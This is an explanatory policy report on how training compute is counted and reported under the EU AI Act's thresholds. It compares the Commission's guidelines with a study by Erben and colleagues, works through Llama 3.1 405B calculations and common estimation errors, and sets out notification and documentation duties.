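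The EU has another way to cover some of these students. The European Commission treats further development by the same provider after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques involved. This suggests that a student would share the classification of a systemic-risk teacher if the same company made both, whatever the student's own compute total. If a different company distilled the student by querying the teacher online, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would have to designate the student individually.

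### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to combine their strengths. Suppose a company makes two specialised versions of a base model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, spending 1.5 × 10^24 on each, and then merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add both specialisations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Neither version alone would have crossed the threshold. The guidelines give the same total, although they don't discuss a shared base. Erben and colleagues concede that this method overstates the effect of merging, which usually adds much less capability than its compute would suggest.

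A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and activates only a few of them for each token. If a developer trains one from scratch, only the operations performed in training count. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A developer who used the full parameter count would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly notify the Commission.

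The two documents differ on how to count compute when a developer assembles the experts from finished models. For a combination of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they expect the combined model to draw mostly on abilities its components already had. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all integrated parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. If each of the ten components had instead used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined model would be below the threshold under the study's rule but at eight times the threshold under the Commission's.

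Erben and colleagues recognised that a developer could exploit their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this and preferred the simpler method. They also wouldn't add up the compute of separate models when a developer only connects them with software that sends each question to the most suitable one, because this changes no parameters.

### Reinforcement learning and two contrasting cases

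AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, a search procedure used the neural network to explore possible continuations and found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network towards that move. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would have left out 99.8 per cent of the computation.

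Erben and colleagues would include the search. The positions it produced reflected the network's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model. The Commission's general rule would also include the search, since it clearly contributed to the system's capabilities. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't have applied to it. But reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, with answers in place of moves.

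The case also exposes a weakness in the Commission's narrower measure. A general-purpose model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same proportions as AlphaGo Zero would exceed the threshold for systemic risk. But if generating answers doesn't "directly" contribute to parameter updates, the model's total on the narrower measure would be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, too low to meet the 10^23 criterion for being general-purpose. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase to include AlphaGo Zero's search, but the Commission hasn't said whether it reads the phrase so broadly. It could still classify such a model as general-purpose based on its abilities, because the 10^23 criterion is only indicative.

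The treatment of helper models also differs. The Commission excludes the training of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues don't discuss value functions by name, but they would count both models whenever each one's training depends on the other. A value function often trains alongside the main model and can be just as large, so the difference in counted compute could be substantial.

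Preference tuning of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B, is the opposite case. The institute collected answers to a set of prompts from its own model and several others, had another capable model rate them, and paired better answers with worse ones. The training software then compared each answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under a fixed earlier version, and adjusted the parameters to favour the better answer.

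The computation used to produce the answers and ratings doesn't count under the study's test, because other developers could reuse them. The fixed version's calculations count because they are useful only for training this model. Tuning took six operations per parameter per token, and the fixed version took two more. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the base model. The guidelines would also count the computation for the answers and ratings if they were private, but even several times 5 × 10^20 FLOP would be too small to affect the provider's total when rounded to two significant figures.

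Preference tuning nevertheless raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal, but warn that methods using so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk. An official who looked only at total compute would have no reason to notice these methods.

### Testing the 20 per cent exemption

Erben and colleagues derived the 20 per cent figure from measurement error. The two usual ways of estimating training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in their data, and combining them reduced the discrepancy to about 18 per cent. They rounded this up and reasoned that smaller items would fall within the margin of error.

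Most of the post-training that Erben and colleagues knew about was well below the limit. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of its pre-training. DeepSeek-R1, at about 20 per cent, is right at the limit, and is the only model near it for which they had a figure. A small revision to that estimate would determine whether DeepSeek had to track its post-training in detail. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have expected such a large share.

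The exemption causes the most trouble for models just above the compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 18 per cent of it for post-training. If it leaves out post-training, its count falls to 9.8 × 10^24 and it doesn't notify anyone. A model with a true total of up to almost 1.25 × 10^25 could stay below the threshold this way. This assumes that exempt items are left out of the total. The study mostly describes an exemption from detailed tracking, but it also says that the authority can require a developer to count a technique explicitly, which implies that the developer may otherwise omit it.

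The exemption works better for models with much larger post-training shares. If reinforcement learning takes half of a model's compute, the developer has to track it, and can't avoid this by dividing it into small stages because the limit applies to all untracked items together. The gap just above the threshold would also be easy to close, because a developer already needs a rough estimate of the exempt items to certify that they are below 20 per cent, and it could add that estimate to its total.

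The European Commission didn't adopt the exemption. Its guidelines allow a 30 per cent error margin in the estimate to cover uncertainty, but a provider can't use the margin to leave out a stage it knows about. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning update the model's parameters directly, so both count towards the total, however small they are. The developer at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission.

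### When a company modifies another firm's model

In the European Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicative criterion for such a change. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The preference tuning of Tülu used about 1/25,000 of that.

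The 2025 consultation draft was much stricter. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it presumed that a company became a provider once it used a third of 10^22 FLOP to modify a model, whatever the size of the original model. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on about 70 billion tokens would reach that limit. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so under the final rule a company could train it on up to about 5 trillion more tokens before becoming a provider. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same additional data requires more computation. A fixed limit would have penalised companies for modifying large models, even if their changes were no greater than those others made to small models.

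Many companies won't know how much compute the original developer used. If a company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. The limit is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is any other general-purpose model.

This fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use ten times as much compute as one that doesn't. For an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it can use sixty times as much. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, or to choose a model with a published parameter and token count. The higher fallback would rise if the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory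 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026.

If a company exceeds the limit when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, it has to document, as the new provider, only its modification and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk duties, because the Commission doesn't expect the original provider to foresee the effects of such a large change.

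The one-third rule doesn't apply to a provider that modifies its own model, because that compute is added to the model's cumulative total. So it matters who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters, and this will often be the developer.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It also assesses each modification against the model the company started from. Five companies could therefore each add 20 per cent to a model in turn, more than doubling its training compute, without any of them becoming a provider under the indicative criterion.

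## Calculating the figure

Developers have two standard ways to calculate training compute. The hardware-based estimate uses the chips and how long they ran, while the parameter-based estimate uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Both take only a few multiplications, but several common mistakes in the inputs can double or halve the result, which can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

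### The hardware-based estimate

The formula multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum the manufacturer states, in FLOP/s, for the number format used in training, and duration is in seconds. Developers often record the number of chips and the duration together as chip-hours, which they multiply by 3,600 to get chip-seconds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results. If the chips are of different types, the European Commission suggests averaging their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

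Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know. Developers usually measure it by comparing the model's training speed with the chips' theoretical maximum. In its instructions for a benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA divides the number of operations the model needs for one training step by the product of the step's duration, the number of chips and the peak speed of each chip.

The estimate therefore uses peak speed twice, as a factor and in the utilisation figure. If the developer uses the same peak both times, it cancels out, so an error in it does not affect the result. Utilisation measured this way also depends on a count of the model's operations, much like the count behind the parameter-based estimate, so agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

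### The parameter-based estimate

For most language models, developers can use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the chip performs per parameter when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip performs two operations. It multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes four operations. The chip uses one multiplication and one addition to find how the parameter should change, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer.

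If a developer freezes some parameters and trains only the rest, it doesn't have to compute updates for the frozen ones, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six.

The token count has to include repetitions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the criterion of 10^23 for general-purpose models. A developer who counted each token once would get less than 10^21 FLOP.

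The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the same text. The compute needed for attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Attention takes little compute for short texts but can take more than everything else combined for very long ones.

### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta published the inputs for both estimates of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute. The parameters, tokens and utilisation come from its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The chip-hours come from its model card, a short public description of the model. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces the card.

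| | Parameter-based | Hardware-based |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 405 billion parameters; 15.6 trillion tokens | 30.84 million H100-hours; peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s; 41 per cent utilisation |
| Calculation | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | (3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 |
| Result | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta reports 41 per cent utilisation for training on 16,384 chips with texts of 8,192 tokens. It achieved 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 38 per cent with texts of 131,072 tokens. Using 43 per cent would give 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and using 38 per cent would give 4.2 × 10^25.

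The hardware-based estimate is 19 per cent higher than the parameter-based one. Attention explains part of the gap. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent above the simple formula. Based on the dimensions Meta published, attention adds roughly 4 per cent to the computation for a text of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent for one of 131,072. Only about 5 per cent of the training tokens were in longer texts, so the overall effect is modest.

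Idle time may explain most of the rest. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days and reports that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time and the loss was 10 per cent, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed figure. Meta gives only a lower limit for useful time, which is too imprecise to support so close a match. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

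Different ways of counting attention could also account for a few per cent. NVIDIA's figure for one text of 8,192 tokens is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, 9 per cent above the simple formula. Software would produce roughly that figure if it counted comparisons between each token and the whole text, although the model uses only the earlier tokens. If Meta measured its utilisation in the same way, its chips did slightly less useful work than the 41 per cent suggests.

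None of this affects Llama's legal position, since every figure is well above the EU's 10^25 and well below the American 10^26.

### Combining the two estimates

Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The standard deviation was 0.68, so many pairs of estimates were close, but a difference of a factor of two or more wasn't unusual. Developers that publish all these inputs may keep better records than most, so the two methods could agree less closely for other developers' models.

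Erben and colleagues propose that developers report estimates from both methods and that regulators apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. For Llama 3.1 405B, the geometric mean of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. They chose this mean because it treats both methods alike, whichever gives the higher figure.

An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. The choice hardly matters for Llama, since both means round to 4.1 × 10^25, but it can matter when the estimates are far apart. If they are 3.6 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 6.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

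Averaging two estimates of a training run's compute is useful when both are reasonable and nobody knows which is better. If they differ by a factor of two or more, one is almost always wrong, and averaging it with a correct one makes the result worse. The developer should therefore find out why they differ before calculating a mean. Comparing the estimates can also help an official detect misreporting.

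If a regulator wants only one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based estimate, because it is simple and reveals less about the model's design. However, chip-hours don't show what each operation was for, so if a developer trains a model and a helper model on the same chips, its logs may not separate the two. The Commission excludes the training of many helper models, so a developer often needs the parameter-based formula to calculate how much compute to exclude. A developer's hardware logs also can't account for the compute that another company used to generate synthetic data on its own chips.

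### The Commission's examples and margin of error

The European Commission didn't adopt the proposal for two estimates. It lets providers use any method, and in the annex to its guidelines it applies one method to each of eight unnamed models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, illustrates the parameter-based estimate:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

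This model is the largest of the eight but falls below the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds the criterion, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

For the hardware-based estimate, the Commission uses a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. It assumes 50 per cent utilisation:

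370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The parameter-based formula casts doubt on this result. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other language model on the list used. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size. If that is the Commission's unnamed model, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of twelve and fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation may have been far below 50 per cent, or the chip-hours may include other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

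The Commission's 30 per cent error margin is a share of the reported figure. A reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider could honestly conclude that it was below the threshold when it was slightly above. The provider has to use its best judgement about whether its estimate falls within the margin, and has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

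If a provider's estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold, so the provider has good reason to calculate the figure both ways. If the two results differ by the average factor of 1.4, the higher is 40 per cent above the lower, which exceeds the 30 per cent margin if the provider reports the lower figure. The geometric mean of the two results is within 30 per cent of both.

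### Guessing the utilisation

People who don't know a model's utilisation often assume a typical value such as 40 or 50 per cent. The Commission did this for an image model with 1 billion parameters that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at its assumed 50 per cent, with the peak speed rounded to 300 trillion FLOP/s. At 40 per cent it is 8.6 × 10^22, so whether the model exceeds 10^23 depends on the assumed utilisation.

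Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 models show how wrong such a guess can be. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives the same chip-hours as Mozilla's page. The table below applies the 405B model's 41 per cent utilisation to all three sizes. It uses 15 trillion tokens for the smaller models because the model card gives the number only as more than 15 trillion.

| Model | H100-hours | Parameter-based estimate | Hardware-based estimate at 41 per cent | Utilisation at which the two agree |
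|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 14 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 25 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 35 per cent |

The estimate from chip-hours puts Llama 3.1 70B just above the EU threshold at 41 per cent utilisation and just below it at 40 per cent. The parameter-based estimate puts it well below the threshold, and is probably the better guide because the number of parameters and tokens is known and the utilisation isn't. The two estimates agree if utilisation was 25 per cent, which is within the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent. For the 8B model, they agree only at 14 per cent. This is below the usual range, which suggests that the model's chip-hours include idle time or work that the formula doesn't count.

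A wrong utilisation figure usually shows up as a gap between the two estimates. The developer can avoid the problem by using its own measurements for each stage of training, including time when the chips were idle.

### Using the wrong number format

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in an 8-bit format, twice its peak in the 16-bit format that Meta used. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the format affects the calculation only by changing the peak speed.

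Using the 8-bit peak for Llama 3.1 405B with Meta's utilisation figure of 41 per cent would double the hardware-based estimate to 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Replacing Meta's figure with a guess of 50 per cent would raise it further to 1.1 × 10^26, above the American thresholds. The opposite error can leave a model unreported. Suppose a developer trains a model in the 8-bit format with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak. If it then multiplies that utilisation by the 16-bit peak, it gets 8 × 10^24 and wrongly concludes that it needn't notify the Commission.

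A hardware-based estimate that is almost exactly double or half the parameter-based one suggests this mistake. When a training run uses several formats, the developer has to calculate each stage with the peak for its format. If operations in different formats run on the same chip and can't be separated in the logs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format. This may overstate the total, but it won't put a model below the threshold that should be above it.

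Very low precision is harder to account for. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simple additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models. They derive this factor from the energy the operations use, which is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to count all operations equally. At 0.16, training a model with the same size and token count as Llama 3.1 405B would count as only 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

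### Counting inactive parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, *UberWeb* and Erben et al. include only the active parameters in the formula. The Commission's version uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer who applies it to a mixture-of-experts model can greatly overstate the compute.

In the earlier example, this mistake turned 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP into 5.4 × 10^25, but checking the total against the chip-hours would reveal it. At 40 per cent utilisation, the true amount takes about 2.5 million H100-hours. To perform 5.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, the chips would have to run at six times their peak speed.

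### Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation

Chips can often perform a multiplication and the following addition in a single instruction, so some engineers count the pair as one operation. The formula then has a factor of 3 instead of 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would appear to use 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, when the correct figure is 1.5 × 10^25.

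Chip manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations when they state peak speeds. If a developer counts the pair as one, its parameter-based estimate should be half the hardware-based one, so comparing the two should expose the error. This check fails if the developer also used the halved count to measure utilisation. The measured utilisation would then be half the true value, and both estimates would give the same wrong figure. The only sign of the error would be an unusually low utilisation.

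### Including recomputed operations

During the forward pass, the software stores intermediate results for the backward pass. To save memory, it can delete some of them and recalculate them later. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated calculations, but a tool that records everything the chip does will include them. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP excluding the repeated calculations, but the chips may perform 1.2 × 10^25 in total. A provider that reported the higher figure would notify the Commission unnecessarily.

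In this case, the hardware-based estimate is up to a third higher than the parameter-based one. The developer can correct for this by using a utilisation figure that covers only the operations the model needs, as NVIDIA's formula does. Meta didn't need this correction for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, because it fitted the intermediate results for texts of 8,192 tokens into memory without recomputing them.

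### Mixing up published inputs

Outsiders who estimate a model's compute can also take the wrong numbers from a correct document. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16.55 trillion tokens using 39.3 million GPU-hours. That GPU-hour total covers all three Llama 3.1 models, and using it raises the hardware-based estimate to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The token count comes from Meta's calculation of the ideal amount of data for a slightly smaller model, and it raises the parameter-based estimate to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

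Assumptions about text length can cause larger errors. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, gives 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 3.5 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Assuming that every training text was 131,072 tokens long gives a result close to the higher figure. Developers typically use such long texts for only a small part of training, as Meta did, so the simple formula is probably much more accurate.

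The Commission's guidance on when attention is small enough to ignore doesn't help with such cases. According to a footnote, the simple formula suits models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For a text of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The test would make sense if it used the model's width (the number of values representing each token) instead of its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is not far above 11,000, so the revised test would correctly show that attention matters for texts of that length. A developer that trains mainly on long texts should therefore calculate attention separately, even if its model passes the Commission's test.

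## Reporting a training run: when to notify and what to hand over

A provider in the EU notifies the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or when it knows that it will. The provider also records the compute in a longer file on the model, which the AI Office can ask to see. The US Commerce Department proposed a different system in 2024, with notices due on four fixed dates a year, but never put it into force. California and New York require developers to publish documents about their largest models, but these don't have to state the training compute.

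### The EU notification

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of 27 July 2026), a provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first.

The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. It doesn't list the number of chips, parameters or tokens as separate items, although a provider could hardly describe its method without mentioning some of them.

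A provider that contests the classification has to reveal much more. The Commission strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the data processing, the training techniques, and the tools and text lengths it expects the model to handle. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the Commission's file and respond.

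The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include each model's training compute, so the public may learn that a model is classified as systemic-risk without learning how much compute was used to train it.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties then apply from when the model met the condition, even if the designation comes later.

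### When a provider "knows"

Article 52 doesn't say when a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112*, a part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that providers can know this before training ends, because training takes considerable preparation and they allocate the computing resources in advance.

The European Commission concludes from this that providers should estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. The estimate must cover cumulative compute, including any post-training and private synthetic data the provider already plans. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use during training and after release, and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

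The wording of the Commission's guidelines is stricter than the Act's. Under the Act, notification is due when the provider knows that the model "will" meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, it may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. A provider that puts the chance at 70 per cent wouldn't ordinarily say it knows the model will meet the threshold, but it might still have to notify.

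Erben and colleagues considered six possible moments for notification, from the first infrastructure plans to the end of training. They recommend the moment when the provider commits its chips to a final configuration. By then the provider can reliably estimate the run's compute but hasn't used most of it. A month or two earlier, the estimate would still be rough. If the provider waits until training ends, the figure is accurate but officials can no longer ask for precautions during the run.

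The study gives three different timings for when a provider commits its chips: days to two weeks before training in one table, one to three weeks in the summary, and three to four weeks in the summary's recommendation. The difference matters because the provider has to notify within two weeks of committing. A provider that commits four weeks ahead has to notify at least two weeks before training starts, while one that commits a week ahead could notify as late as a week after the start.

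For a run well above the threshold, the provider may know much earlier that the model will cross it. If the provider reserves 16,384 H100 chips for 90 days for a single run, the chips would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations even at 20 per cent utilisation, the bottom of the usual range. The provider can work this out before it has settled the architecture. A reservation isn't conclusive, because the provider might divide the chips between several models and experiments. But if internal documents assign the whole cluster to one model, it would be hard to argue that the provider learned the outcome only in the final weeks.

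The date is harder to settle for a run close to 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation is uncertain before training starts, but once the provider has fixed the number of parameters and tokens, the parameter-based formula gives the total, and poor utilisation only makes the run longer. Utilisation does affect the total if the provider has the chips for a fixed period and plans to train on as many tokens as it can in that time. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to say what level of certainty counts as knowledge, and "reasonably likely" is only a partial answer.

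They also expect it to become harder to tell when a developer has committed to a training run. Some developers may start updating a model continuously, so that compute builds up without a clear start or end. In that case, Erben and colleagues would require the provider to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The Commission's instruction to monitor compute throughout a model's life partly addresses this, but it doesn't set how far ahead the provider has to forecast.

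### Notifying in stages

Erben and colleagues recommend three notices for each model: one when the provider has decided how much compute to allocate, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. They concede that the first may have "limited value for risk-assessment purposes" because the model doesn't exist yet. An official would learn from it that a large model is coming and roughly when, but not whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

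The early notice is more useful for preparation. Erben and colleagues give the example of an authority that needs four weeks to set up its tests and assign experts, and so would have to hear about the model at least that long before completion. Large runs typically take two to six months, so a notice at the start would leave enough time.

They would also ask for much more in the first notice than the Commission does:

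- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the expected utilisation and the number format
- the method of estimating compute, with assumptions about the architecture, the size of the dataset and hardware failures
- the shortest and longest expected duration
- a timetable with milestones and an expected completion date

An official could use these data to repeat the provider's calculation before training begins. But most of the items describe the size of the run and give little information about what the model might be able to do.

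*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes a list that covers risk more directly. Besides the dates and the expected FLOP, companies could share the capability level they expect and whether it approaches any of their own risk thresholds. They could also describe the pre-training data, including any biological sequence data, and explain how they will monitor the model's abilities during training. They could share some of this publicly and some only with trusted partners. The expected capability level would still be a forecast by the company that wants to train the model.

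Erben and colleagues mention that the authority could test such forecasts by asking a provider to predict the model's later test results from early ones. Poor predictions would be evidence that the provider didn't understand how its model was developing, and the authority could then consider extra requirements.

The Commission's guidelines provide for only one notice when a model crosses the threshold, so a provider that notifies based on a forecast doesn't have to send a second notice with the measured total. The provider records that total in its technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only if it asks.

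### The documentation behind the figure

Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, even if their models were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt, unless they have systemic risk. As Erben and colleagues quote it, Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

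The units and precision for these items come from the Code of Practice, not the annex. The Code is voluntary, and providers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits signatories to completing the documentation by the time they place the model on the market, updating it when the facts change, and keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's market date. Signatories can use the form supplied with the Code or record the same information in another way. A separate chapter covers the additional documentation that Annex XI requires for systemic-risk models.

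The *Model Documentation Form* has different levels of detail for the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products).

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | No |
| Method of measuring compute | Yes | Yes | No |
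| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip, to one significant figure | A range, such as one to three months | No |
| Number of parameters | Total, to two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Types of data and categories of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
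| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | No |
| Compute needed for a sample task after training | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same | No |

Signatories give downstream providers the information meant for them without being asked. If a downstream provider needs more to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must answer its request within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

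Officials receive information only on request, and national authorities send their requests through the AI Office. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Officials must keep the data confidential. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of the information, but signatories don't have to.

The form gives the AI Office enough data to roughly check the training compute of an ordinary model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rounded entries would be 4.1 × 10^11 parameters and 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. The parameter-based formula gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 from the exact inputs.

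The same check can fail badly for other models. On the form, providers report the total number of parameters, not the number active for each token, so an official who applied the formula to a mixture-of-experts model could overstate its compute many times over. Providers also report the size of the dataset, so an official would understate the compute for a model trained repeatedly on the same data unless the provider explained the repetition in its description of the training process.

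A check based on hardware is less precise. Meta used about 1.285 million H100-days to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the form would let it record this as 1 × 10^6. At Meta's reported utilisation of 41 per cent, the rounded entry gives 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the exact one gives 4.5 × 10^25. The form has no separate entry for utilisation, so an official might have to ask for that too.

Providers can also leave the energy entry blank if they can't estimate it because a compute provider or hardware company hasn't given them critical information, but they have to say what is missing. The form allows providers to estimate energy from the amount of compute, but that estimate can't serve as independent evidence that the compute total is correct.

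Providers of older models have more time to prepare the documentation. EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, reports that models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

### A timeline for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 54 days on 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The developer also plans fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It should therefore notify the Commission of the combined total, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

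The table compares the developer's duties under the EU procedure with the three notices that Erben and colleagues propose. It assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| Date | Event | EU procedure | Staged notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The developer fixes the design and commits the chips | The two weeks start, if the developer didn't already know | First notice, with details of the cluster and design |
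| 1 March | Pre-training starts | Last day to notify | |
| About 19 March | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The presumption of high-impact capabilities applies | |
| 24 April | Pre-training ends at 3.0 × 10^25 | No new notice | Second notice, with measured figures |
| Mid-June | Post-training ends at 3.3 × 10^25 | No new notice | Third notice, for the final model |
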